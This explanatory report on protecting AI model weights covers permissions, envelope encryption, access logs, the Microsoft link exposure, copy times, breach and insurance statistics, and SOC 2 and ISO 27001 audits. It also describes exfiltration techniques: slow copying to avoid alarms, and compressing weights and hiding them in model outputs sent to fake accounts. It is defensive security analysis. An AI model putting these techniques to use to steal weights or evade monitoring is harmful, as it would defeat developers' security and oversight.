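A storage administrator could grant themselves permission to read the encrypted files but would still need the key, which a separate administrator controls without having access to the files. An intruder has to take over both accounts, or find one that already holds both permissions, as the backup program's account did in the imagined intrusion at the start. With the permissions separated, the backup program can copy the weights but not decrypt them. For this to work on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the company would have to encrypt the weights itself before uploading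 them, because a program there normally can't download an encrypted file without permission to use its key.

Parts of this design go beyond SL2. RAND doesn't require permissions to expire until SL3. At SL2, the security team must track who has access to what and frequently remove permissions that nobody needs. Automatic expiry handles much of this without anyone having to remember to do it. SL2 also allows a model's whole development team to have access, so a company could have far more researchers in the table's third row than this one does and still meet SL2.

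SL2 also allows researchers to copy the weights to another server without telling anyone, as long as the copy has the same protections. The company must either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. A search program can compute the hash of every large file and compare it with the hashes of known weights, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned copy would not match. The program should therefore also report any unexplained file above a certain size, such as 10 GB. If it runs once a week, the company will find a copy made carelessly after three and a half days on average.

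### Envelope encryption

Cloud stores usually encrypt files with two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a second key, which stays inside the key management system, encrypts the data key. This is envelope encryption. Call the weights W, the data key D and the second key K. When a training job saves the weights, the following happens at AWS:

1. The store asks the key management system for a data key.
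2. The key management system generates D and encrypts it with K. It sends the store both D and the encrypted version, Enc(K, D).
3. The store encrypts the weights to get Enc(D, W), then removes D from its memory.
4. The store saves Enc(D, W) and Enc(K, D) side by side.

When a customer-facing server loads the weights, the steps run in reverse:

1. The store checks that the server may read the file and sends Enc(K, D) to the key management system.
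2. If the server may use K, the key management system decrypts D and sends it to the store.
3. The store decrypts W, removes D from memory and sends the weights to the server over an encrypted connection.

Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* explains that K, the key that encrypts the data keys, never leaves the key management system. Google's system accepts at most 64 KiB at a time, which is too little for the weights but enough for a data key, which is only a few dozen bytes long. Google Cloud recommends generating a new data key every time a program writes the data, so a thief who gets one data key can decrypt only one version of one file.

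What a thief gains depends on what they control:

| The thief has | Result |
|---|---|
| A disk from the data centre | Encrypted weights and an encrypted data key, both useless without K |
| An account that may read the file but not use K | The store refuses the download |
| An account that may use K but not read the file | A key with nothing to open |
| An account with both permissions | Readable weights |
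| Control of the server that runs the model | Readable weights, from the server's memory |

Encryption doesn't slow down a thief whose account has permission to both read and decrypt the file. According to AWS, a user who downloads an encrypted file doesn't need to name the key. The store checks that the account may decrypt the file and then decrypts it automatically. Anyone using an engineer's session can therefore get the decrypted file as easily as the engineer can.

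A company can also have encryption without a separate key permission. Since January 2023, AWS has encrypted every new file by default, at no charge, with keys that the storage service manages. This protects the data if someone steals a disk. To control who may use the key, the company has to choose the key management system instead. Even then, a program that only saves new weights may hold a key permission that could decrypt old ones, because AWS requires permission to decrypt for uploading a file in several parts, the usual method for very large files. Only the file permission then prevents the program from reading the old weights.

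The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix, because ordinary hardware can't run a model on encrypted weights. The main proposal is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the weights in a protected area of memory that even the server's administrator can't read. RAND's experts strongly favoured it, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't ready for production use and placed it at SL4. The more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Neither is part of SL2, so an SL2 company has to keep intruders off the servers that run its models.

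### What the access log should contain

RAND requires a record of which account opened the weights, and when, even at SL1. A cloud store doesn't necessarily keep one. AWS's *WKLD.07* warns that the default log covers events such as creating or deleting a storage area, but not reads of individual files. It advises customers to turn on file-level logging, which costs extra, for any store with sensitive data. A company with the default log and encryption would have no record of who read its weights.

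The key management system can fill part of this gap, because AWS can log each use of a key with the name of the file. But AWS also offers a setting that sends fewer requests to the key management system, which cuts the cost of those requests by up to 99%. With this setting on, the key log includes only the storage area's name, so it no longer shows which model somebody opened.

To be useful in an investigation, each entry should record:

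- the person or program, including the person behind a shared role
- the time, the file and its version
- the action, such as listing, reading, copying or changing a permission
- the amount of data sent, and the address that requested it
- whether the store allowed or refused the request.

SL2 also requires a log that nobody can edit. The company can send each entry immediately to a separate account, where the storage allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions for a fixed period. An intruder who controls the weight store then can't erase the record of what they did, but they might turn off logging before doing anything else, so turning it off should raise an alarm.

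Other events that deserve an alarm include:

- an account reading a folder it has never used, like the backup program in the research folders
- a program's credential arriving from an address outside the company's network
- an account listing many storage areas in a few minutes, or getting a run of refusals
- a change of permissions followed soon afterwards by a read of the weights.

RAND's list of anomalies for SL3 adds sudden increases in data volume, unusually long connections and a jump in the number of connections. Total volume is a poor signal on its own. If 200 customer-facing servers each load the 1 TB model once a day, they read 200 TB, and a thief who copies the model once adds only 0.5% to that day's total. The copy stands out if the alarm compares each account with its own history, because a researcher's account that normally reads a few gigabytes has suddenly read a thousand.

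Alarms also have to catch intruders who use no malware. An intruder with a valid account can do everything with the company's own tools, which is known as living off the land. A guide to event logging by ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and agencies from several allied countries devotes a section to detecting it. One method that suits weights is a honeypot, a large file with a tempting name that no employee or program has any reason to open. Almost any read of it is suspicious, so it produces few false alarms. RAND lists honeypots at SL3, but a single decoy file costs very little.

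If nobody watches the log, it helps only after the theft. Investigators can use it to identify the stolen model and the account the thief used, and the company can close that account, but the thief still has the weights.

### One link to 38 terabytes

In June 2023 the cloud security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 TB of private files, as it describes in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The researchers had put a link in a public code repository so that readers could download image-recognition models, but the link gave access to the whole storage account. The private files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

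The link was a shared access signature, a web address with a signed permission built in. Whoever creates one chooses what it opens, what the holder can do there and when it expires. Somebody at Microsoft made all three settings too permissive. The link covered the entire account and let anyone change or delete files as well as read them. After its first expiry date in 2021, somebody extended it to 2051. The link was public for almost three years.

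This single mistake bypassed most of the controls in the SL2 store. MFA didn't stop visitors with the link, because they never had to log in. Encryption didn't stop them either, because the store decrypts files for any request with a valid signature. The account still looked private to an administrator. Microsoft's cloud had no record that the link existed, because the creator's browser had signed it. The cloud would have logged the link's use only if somebody had turned on logging for that account.

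Microsoft (2023) reports that its scanner for leaked secrets had detected this link, but the company wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. Wiz reported the link on 22 June, and Microsoft disabled it on 24 June. Microsoft says the link exposed no customer data.

The private files don't appear to have included the weights of an important model, and neither account mentions a theft. But AI companies are in a similar situation, because their researchers often share files too large for email. The permission to change files was also dangerous. Wiz points out that the published models used a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have replaced them with versions that infected every user.

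Wiz, which sells tools for finding such links, says its scans often find ones with very long or unlimited lifetimes at other organisations too. Wiz has a commercial interest in saying so, but the cloud does let links last indefinitely. Intruders can also create such links themselves, to get back into a store after the company has closed the account they first used. Microsoft recommends links that last an hour or less and give access to as little as possible. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything the company shares with outsiders, which would have limited this mistake to files that were already public. For weights, the company can disable links of this kind altogether.

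### How long a copy takes

Whether the size of the weights gives the company time to notice a theft depends on the speed of the connection. The time to copy a file at full speed is

time = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second.

For 1 TB at 10 Gbit/s, this gives 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 10<sup>10</sup> = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table also includes a 250 GB version, because weights often take up 16 bits each and RAND notes that models still perform decently at 4 bits.

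| Speed | 1 TB | 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |

SL2 requires a qualified team on call day and night but sets no deadline for it to act. Suppose the log entry triggers an alarm after 5 minutes, the person on call takes 15 minutes to get to a computer, and they need another 30 minutes to be sure enough to close the account. That would be a good response, but in those 50 minutes a thief could copy the whole terabyte at 10 Gbit/s, or 375 GB at 1 Gbit/s. The loss is small only at 100 Mbit/s, at which the thief would get 37.5 GB.

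Response times vary widely. In 2022, Cloudflare's team blocked a fake login page on company devices within three minutes after staff reported it. Microsoft took two days to disable the link, which is more typical when several teams need to act. In two days, a thief could copy more than 2 TB at 100 Mbit/s. Both response times start from a report, and intruders often go unnoticed for much longer than any copying time in the table.

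A careful thief would copy the weights below full speed. Copying 1 TB over three months takes only about 1 Mbit/s, less than a typical video call, and RAND's OC3 category allows for operations lasting several months. A slow copy gives the company more time to notice the theft but makes it harder to spot, so the company needs an alarm that adds up each account's reads over weeks.

The company can also limit the speed of its outgoing connection. If its team needs up to four hours to respond, a limit of 550 Mbit/s would make copying 1 TB take slightly longer than that. This should rarely affect servers that only send text to customers. A program could also suspend an account within seconds if the account reads too much data. This suits research accounts best, because interrupting one researcher over a false alarm is tolerable, but interrupting the public service is not. SL2 requires neither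 measure.

### An experiment with compressed weights

Limits like these depend on how small a thief can make the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested this on published models. A thief can compress a model much more than usual, because ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs quickly, while a thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later with some further training.

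The attacker in the experiment already controls a server that runs the model and can read the decrypted weights. At an SL2 company, most of the defences have failed by then. The defender in the experiment still inspects all outgoing traffic and limits its volume, which SL2 doesn't require, so the attacker must hide the weights in the model's normal answers to fake customer accounts.

Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this takes as

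T = M × c / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the data each customer receives per day, N the number of fake accounts and s the share of the data that can hide something. If the daily chance of detection is p, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>. They assume a 3.6 TB model, roughly what outsiders have guessed for GPT-4, and p = 0.1%. The next table applies their formula with the highest values they consider for the attacker, 200,000 accounts a day and a tenth of the output.

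| Customers receive | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days, 0.2% success | 188 days, 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days, 89% | 4 days, over 99% |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days, 99% | 4.5 hours, over 99% |

The formula is useful for comparing defences, but the percentages are very uncertain. The chance of detection is fixed at 0.1% a day however much data the attacker moves, a limitation Brown and colleagues acknowledge. If it were 1%, the uncompressed theft with text and images would succeed 31% of the time, but the compressed one would still succeed 96% of the time. Running 200,000 accounts would also strain a criminal group, since RAND's OC3 budget ceiling of $1 million leaves $5 for each account.

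Brown and colleagues' compression results are more modest than the 16 to 100 times with minimal losses that they claim in their paper's summary. They compressed two small models, trained them further and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
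| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The claim of 16-fold compression is based on the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which is closer to 14-fold, and that model lost 1.6 points. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, about half its lead over guessing, but it had only a twentieth as much repair training, so a patient thief might do better. For ratios above 100, Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, but they didn't run full tests of what the model could still do. Larger models compress better by that measure, which would be bad for frontier developers if the same is true of performance.

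RAND advised defenders who set output limits to assume that a model can be compressed to a tenth of its file size or less. The best tested compression already slightly exceeds that minimum. Compressed 14 times, the 1 TB model shrinks to about 72 GB, which takes 10 minutes to copy at 1 Gbit/s. To make copying take four hours, the limit would have to be 40 Mbit/s, instead of 550 Mbit/s for the uncompressed model. The thief would also have to run the compression on the company's servers, and the extra computing might reveal the theft.

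Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Another defence keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

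They consider a watermark the most promising. It hides a short code in the weights that records where and when the company stored that copy. Adding the code took a tenth of a second, and the code survived ordinary further training. They didn't test whether it survives deliberate attempts to remove it, and heavy compression might damage it because compression alters all the weights. A watermark can't stop a theft, but it could help a company prove that a model on somebody else's server is its own and find out which of its storage locations leaked.

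For an SL2 company, limits on outgoing data probably do more to protect the weights than permissions, encryption or logs. Brown and colleagues also suggest keeping the model's servers apart from those that produce images and audio, so that the model's servers need to send out only text. By their formula, this lengthens the theft from days to months.

### Tight access and research speed

Restricting access to weights can slow research. Researchers debug models, fine-tune them and study how they work internally, often without knowing in advance which part they will need. If they have to request access and wait a day for each new question, they try fewer ideas. Restrictions can also backfire, because a researcher who has waited two days for access has a good reason to keep a private copy for next time.

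RAND recommends copy-resistant interfaces at SL3, since most uses of the weights don't require unrestricted read access. For fine-tuning, the company could offer one function that runs an input through the model and returns the result, and another that returns the corrections used in training. The security team has to check such functions carefully, because even a function that returns only one chosen weight would let a researcher copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

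For more open-ended work, researchers can run any code they like on a server that releases little data. One of RAND's examples is a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher. That is enough for test scores and charts, but copying a 1 TB model through one account would take 83 years, or 6 years if the model were compressed 14 times. Using many accounts would be faster. RAND suggests limiting the number of accounts with quotas to, for example, 50, which together could send out 600 GB in a year. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take the compressed model in about six weeks, so the company also needs a limit on the total. RAND's example of a total limit is 1% of the model's size per year, which is one-sixtieth of what the 50 accounts could send.

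These interfaces reduce the conflict but don't remove it. Some research produces far more than 1 GB of results, and somebody has to build and maintain the system. An SL2 company can start with easier steps. It can approve routine requests automatically within minutes and let the access expire at the end of the day, so nobody has a reason to hoard copies. It can also leave smaller experimental models under looser rules, since RAND is concerned with research on large trained models. Researchers could then test an idea on a small model first and request the valuable weights only if it works.

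## Insurance claims and breach statistics

Permissions, encryption and limits on outgoing data matter only once an intruder is inside. Large sets of records on real break-ins show how intruders usually get in and how long they stay before someone notices. Insurance records also include companies that made no claim, so analysts can compare those companies with the ones that did.

### How intruders get in

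Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries from late 2024 to late 2025. Google Cloud's figures come from the targeted attacks that Mandiant, its incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The table shows how the break-ins began in cases where investigators could tell.

| First way in | Verizon | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
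| Software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Voice calls | Part of "pretexting", 6% | 11% |
| Access from another intruder's break-in | No separate figure | 10% |
| Malicious or infected website | No separate figure | 8% |
| Insider | Left out | 6% |
| Supplier | 48% (any involvement) | 5% |

Pretexting means winning someone's trust with an invented story, often over the phone.

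Software flaws come first in both columns, at nearly a third. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this is the first time in the DBIR's 19-year history that credential theft hasn't led. Security Point Break (2026), a security news site, points out that part of the drop comes from Verizon now counting pretexting as a separate route. Attackers also use stolen logins after they get in. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* notes that attackers abused credentials at some stage of 39% of breaches, three times the share that began that way.

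These shares don't measure how well a control works. Suppose 100 break-ins include 20 through software flaws and 30 through stolen passwords. If MFA then prevents 20 of the password cases, the share of software flaws rises from 20% to 25%, even though their number hasn't changed. A low share for stolen passwords could mean that MFA is working or that criminals have found an easier way in.

The two columns differ partly because they cover different cases. Verizon pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers. Money is a motive in most of these breaches, including 98% of those in finance and 87% in manufacturing. Mandiant counts only its own investigations and found attempts to make money in 30% of them. Some of the other 70% may involve criminals whom the victim stopped early, but spies probably account for a much larger share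 of Mandiant's cases than of Verizon's.

Different definitions explain much of the remaining gap between the reports' figures, especially for suppliers. Verizon counts a breach if a supplier was involved at any point, and links the rise in such breaches to companies' growing reliance on outside services and software. Google Cloud counts a case only if the intruder used a foothold at one organisation to enter another. Whichever figure is closer to an AI company's risk, suppliers are slow to fix weak login security. Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organisations had completely fixed missing or badly configured MFA on their cloud accounts.

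Voice calls, insiders and suppliers together account for 22% of Mandiant's cases, and SL2 does relatively little to prevent any of them. Some callers talked employees into authorising a malicious app, and others posed as employees and asked the help desk to reset a login, neither of which a FIDO key prevents. Most of the insiders were North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, but Mandiant also found criminals who had bribed employees or contractors for access. RAND's experts thought bribery would work well for crime syndicates, but Mandiant's cases suggest that syndicates seldom need it, perhaps because cheaper methods still work.

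In 10% of cases, one group broke in and passed the access to another, sometimes within 30 seconds. This makes RAND's distinction between opportunists and syndicates less clear, because an opportunist who happens to get into an AI company may have no use for the weights but could sell the access to a group that does.

### How long they stay

In half of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders had been inside for at least 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 days in 2024. How long it took depended on who noticed:

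| Who noticed | Share of cases | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | 52% | 9 days |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security firm | 34% | 26 days |
| The attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |

Companies found a larger share of intrusions themselves in 2025 than in 2024, when they found only 43%. But 38% of the 2025 intrusions lasted more than a month, and 14 days is plenty of time to steal a 1 TB model, even over a slow connection.

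The median time to discover an intrusion probably understates how long a theft of weights would go unnoticed. It excludes intrusions that nobody has discovered, and extortion cases lower it because extortionists want their victims to know. A group that plans to use or sell a stolen model has the same reason to stay hidden as a spy, and Google Cloud reports a median of 122 days for espionage. An extortionist might announce the theft within a week, but would already have copied the files.

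### What companies tell their insurers

Breach reports contain only victims, so they can't show whether companies with a given control suffer less. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, tries to answer this. Marsh McLennan is an insurance broker and adviser whose clients fill in a long security questionnaire. It matched their answers with a year of American claims, from November 2020 to November 2021, including incidents that clients reported but that led to no payment. For each control it calculated

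ratio = (chance of a claim without the control) / (chance of a claim with it).

A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had claims twice as often as companies with it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the ratio, the share of companies with the control, and the overall claim rate of 9.6%. This assumes that the overall rate holds for the companies that answered.

| Control | Ratio | Companies that have it | Claim rate with it | Claim rate without it |
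|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening (a tool that enforces secure settings on every machine) | 5.58 | 96% | 8% | 45% |
| Central limits on administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| Security monitoring with alerts | 2.19 | 88% | 8% | 18% |
| Target of 7 days to patch high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% | 5% | 11% |
| Phishing drills at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% | 9% | 16% |
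| Target of 7 days to patch critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% | 8% | 12% |

Marsh McLennan presents hardening as the most effective control by a wide margin. But only 4% of the companies lacked it, and a company that didn't manage its own settings in 2021 probably lacked many other controls too. The lack of hardening alone probably doesn't raise the chance of a claim from 8% to 45%. Even if it did, hardening the last 4% would only lower the overall rate from 9.6% to about 8%. If patching fully explained the ratio of claim rates for high-severity patching, universal adoption would lower the overall rate to 5%. But companies reported their patching targets, which many miss.

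MFA had a surprisingly weak link to fewer claims. Companies that required it for remote access, administrators and their most sensitive data had a ratio of 1.44, or about 31% fewer claims. When measured separately, the three requirements had ratios of 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84, where a ratio below 1 means that companies with the control had more claims. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA does not help much unless a company uses it everywhere. That is plausible, but the ratios could also be low because bigger or more attractive targets adopted MFA sooner.

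This result is consistent with Microsoft's estimate that MFA reduces account takeovers by 99%. Microsoft counted takeovers of individual accounts, whereas a company can make a claim after any kind of attack, including one through an unpatched server. MFA can therefore protect nearly every account that has it while preventing only a third of a company's claims.

### Careful companies and favourable answers

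The patching rows are some evidence that the ratios don't measure the effect of the controls alone. A 7-day target for high-severity flaws has a higher ratio than the same target for critical flaws, which are more dangerous. The most likely reason is that only unusually disciplined companies commit to patching less urgent flaws so quickly, and they also do many other things well. Marsh McLennan analyzed each control separately and warns that companies often use them together, so multiplying the ratios wouldn't give the controls' combined effect.

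Experiments provide a rough check on the result for phishing drills. A ratio of 1.76 corresponds to 43% fewer claims, but training employees after they failed a drill cut later failures by only 9.5% in the hospital trial and seemed to make things worse at the other company. The trials tested this training rather than the drills themselves, and they counted clicks and other mistakes instead of claims. The difference is still large enough to suggest that much of the 43% is due to other differences between companies that run drills and those that don't.

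Marsh McLennan's 2025 follow-up study, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, reports that companies that rehearse their response to a break-in are less likely to be broken into, even though a rehearsal helps mainly after an intruder has got in. Marsh's explanation, in Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), is that planning leads companies to behave more securely and put other controls in place. That may be true, but it would make rehearsals partly a marker of a well-run company.

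Companies also answer the questions themselves, and because insurers may refuse those that lack certain controls, applicants have a reason to interpret each question generously. A company that has forgotten an old email system without MFA can honestly answer yes to "Do you require MFA?" Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* puts MFA adoption at close to 90 to 100%, so by 2025 the question did little to distinguish one company from another. The 2025 study found better results among companies that enforce phishing-resistant MFA on all accounts. It also linked each 25% increase in the share of laptops and workstations with software that detects intruders to lower risk.

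NetDiligence's *Ransomware Advisory Board* (2026), a summary of what forensic firms and police see in ransomware cases, reports that attackers routinely get past MFA through weaker login methods that companies still accept.

*Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025* (Lerner, 2026) reports that Marsh's clients in the two countries made 29% fewer cyber claims than in 2024, which Marsh partly credits to better controls such as MFA. But claims started rising again late in the year. Controls don't normally get worse in a few months, so the rise was probably due in part to changes in what attackers were doing.

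Marsh has a financial interest in all of these findings because it arranges cyber insurance and advises companies on security. Its 2023 report recommends that companies use the results to look better to insurers. The figures on hardening and MFA don't obviously favour its business, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying claims data, and the report gives no margins of error.

### The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme

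The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme provides the nearest thing to a test of a government-defined baseline. Organisations earn a certificate by meeting requirements in five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection, and security updates. For the basic certificate, they assess themselves and an outside body reviews their answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests. The scheme resembles SL1 more than SL2 because it doesn't require hardware keys, logs that nobody can edit, or a commissioned break-in attempt.

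Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, cites 2022 insurance data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. Later in 2024, a minister gave a newer figure in a speech published by the government: certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim. In Marsh McLennan's terms, these are ratios of 5 and 12.5. The first is close to the ratio for hardening, and the second is more than twice the hardening ratio.

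Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, but this effect would have to be extreme to explain the whole 80% gap in claims. Suppose the certificate does nothing and careful companies make a fifth as many claims as careless ones. The gap would then reach 80% only if every certified company were careful and every uncertified one careless. If 90% of certified and 40% of uncertified companies were careful, it would be 59%. Some companies also had little choice about certification. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% of current and former certificate holders had first applied mainly because government contracts required it. The certificate therefore probably accounts for some of the gap, but estimating how much would require knowing more about the two groups.

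The evaluation's other evidence is weaker. Of the 606 surveyed organisations that had held the certificate, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But in a comparison survey, the 516 organisations that had never been certified felt about as confident in their own security, which Pye Tait Consulting says is probably due to overconfidence. Among organisations that used the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% couldn't tell.

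The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a wealth management company that asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus. Incidents then fell by about 80%. This case avoids part of the selection problem because the businesses didn't all volunteer, but it has no comparison group, so other changes in the same period may have contributed to the fall.

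Most of these organisations are very different from an AI company. The insurance included with the certificate covers only organisations with a turnover below £20 million and pays up to £25,000. If the claims comparison uses this policy, its results describe small businesses. The scheme is also designed to stop common attacks that use widely available tools, and Pye Tait Consulting states that it doesn't address advanced, targeted attacks.

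### When a group has chosen its target

The insurance figures are evidence that the baseline works against common, profit-driven attacks. They are much weaker evidence about targeted theft, which probably accounts for few of the claims. Suppose 95 of every 100 claims come from opportunists and 5 from groups that targeted a specific company. A control that stops 80% of the opportunists and none of the targeted attacks would cut claims by 76%, while one that stops 80% of both would cut them by 80%. No study of this kind can reliably detect that four-point difference, because differences between careful and careless companies alone can shift the result by far more.

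An AI company with valuable weights may face a very different mix of attacks. If half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed came from groups that deliberately targeted it, the first control would prevent only 40% of those attacks overall, while the second would still prevent 80%.

Weight theft might not appear in the claims. A company notifies its insurer when it discovers an incident, and it may never discover that somebody has copied a model. Very few insured companies hold frontier weights, so even a discovered theft would be one claim among thousands and would hardly change the ratios.

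## What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits show

In SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, an outside auditor checks evidence of a company's security controls, whereas the answers a company gives on an insurer's questionnaire often go unchecked. Many business customers ask for one or both audits before signing a contract. But the company decides much of what the auditor examines, so it can get a good result without the auditor ever looking at the systems that store the weights.

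RAND names neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 in its lists for SL1 and SL2, but the SL2 list refers to other frameworks, such as NIST's guidelines for developing secure software. The first entry under "Standard Compliance" is NIST SP 800-171, which appears at SL3.

### How a SOC 2 examination works

SOC 2 comes from AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and only an independent accounting firm can carry out the examination. The firm uses the criteria in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The company chooses which of the five categories in that title to include. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists 61 criteria, 33 of which apply whichever category the company picks.

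The examination has four main parts:

1. *Description.* The company describes the system it wants the auditor to examine. AICPA has nine criteria for this description. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) highlights two that were new at the time, which require the company to disclose its main commitments to customers and its system incidents.
2. *Assertion.* Management states in writing that the description is accurate and that the controls are suitable.
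3. *Tests.* For a Type I report, the auditor checks the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked throughout a period, usually between three months and a year, and lists each test with its result.
4. *Opinion.* The auditor gives a formal conclusion.

An auditor can't check every event in a year, so for controls that people carry out by hand, auditors usually check a sample. Suppose a company granted 400 new permissions during the period, six of them without approval. If the auditor picks 25 at random, the chance of missing all six is about 68%. For a rule that software enforces, the auditor may instead inspect the setting, which can reveal every exempt account at once.

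When a test finds a failure, the auditor lists it in the report as an exception, but one exception doesn't necessarily prevent a favorable opinion. Under the accounting standard for these examinations, *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, the auditor seeks reasonable assurance that there is no material misstatement, which is a high standard but not certainty. The sample opinion in Keiter's *What you need to know about the auditor opinion* therefore begins "In our opinion, in all material respects". Strike Graph's *Demystifying the SOC 2 report* notes that even an unqualified opinion, the best of the four kinds, can come with exceptions. In the other three, the auditor objects to part of the report, rejects it as a whole, or declines to give an opinion for lack of evidence. A customer who reads only the opinion might miss an exception such as two former employees keeping their access for a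 month.

### Whose information the auditor looks at

The auditor judges the controls against the company's own objectives. AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination, these are the company's commitments to its customers and the requirements the system must meet to keep them. An AI developer typically promises customers that it will protect their prompts and files and keep the service running. But the developer owns the weights and may never have promised customers anything about them. An auditor could therefore examine the service thoroughly and spend little time on whether the weights could be stolen.

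A company that wants a SOC 2 audit to examine its model weights can include them under the confidentiality category, which covers any information the company designates as confidential. AICPA's examples include trade secrets and intellectual property. The company could also make a specific commitment about the weights in its contracts, which the auditor could then test.

The examination also usually covers a system, not the whole company. AICPA allows it to cover a single division or function. If a supplier runs part of the system, management can leave the supplier's controls out of the description, which *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) calls the carve-out method. Many companies that rent servers from a cloud provider do this and rely on the provider's own SOC 2 report. Customers must then read both reports to see whether there is a control that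 neither covers.

The general public can't normally read either one. SOC 2 reports are restricted to people who know enough about the system to understand them, such as customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. A company can publish a SOC 3 report instead, but that report omits the list of tests and results, which is the most informative part.

Another AICPA examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, would suit model weights better. It normally covers a company's entire security programme, including controls that suppliers operate, and the report is suitable for the public. A company can still narrow the scope, but it has to say so in a document that outsiders can read.

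### Broad criteria without a minimum strength

SOC 2 is more demanding than SL2 in some areas. One criterion requires the company to monitor its systems for anomalies that may indicate malicious acts, while SL2 requires only a log that staff can review. Another requires the company to restrict the movement and removal of information, while SL2 doesn't limit how much data may leave. SOC 2's suggested detection measures also cover "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel", although SL2's threat model excludes insiders.

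The criteria don't set a minimum strength for controls. They require the company to restrict access "to meet the entity's objectives" but don't specify which login method is good enough, how quickly to install an update, or how many people may read a file. Each criterion has several points of focus, which are examples of what a good control might include. One example is additional credentials for users who log in from outside the system. But AICPA doesn't require the company or the auditor to assess every point.

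AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but didn't change the criteria, and companies still don't have to meet every point. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) describes new points on installing software patches and on where a company keeps its data, and a revised point that extends access controls to the accounts that programs use. All three matter for protecting weights. Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, notes that the criteria document doesn't define the controls.

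This freedom makes it hard to say which controls a criterion requires. AICPA has matched its criteria to SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, and lists 385 related pairs. Open Security Architecture separately compared the two by having three AI models rate each criterion independently and keeping only the pairs that at least two models chose. Its list includes 135 of AICPA's 385 pairs. The models may have missed some, and AICPA listed every related control, while Open Security Architecture looked for controls that would satisfy the criterion. Still, two companies that meet the same criterion may have rather different protections.

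According to RAND, a company can faithfully follow a flexible security framework and remain insecure, while a rigid framework can distract a company from its particular needs. RAND's levels are closer to the rigid kind, so a SOC 2 report is of limited use for placing a company at SL1 or SL2 unless the reader compares the individual controls.

### How ISO 27001 works

ISO 27001 certifies a management system, meaning the rules, responsibilities and routines by which a company runs its security. The 2022 edition works as follows:

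1. *Scope.* The company decides which activities, sites and systems the management system covers. It has to consider how these depend on the parts it leaves out.
2. *Risk assessment.* It identifies risks to its information, estimates how likely and how harmful each one is, and compares the results with its own rules for which risks are acceptable.
3. *Risk treatment.* It chooses controls for the risks it won't accept, then compares them with Annex A of the standard to see whether it has overlooked any. Annex A lists 93 controls: 37 organisational, 8 about people, 14 physical and 34 technological.
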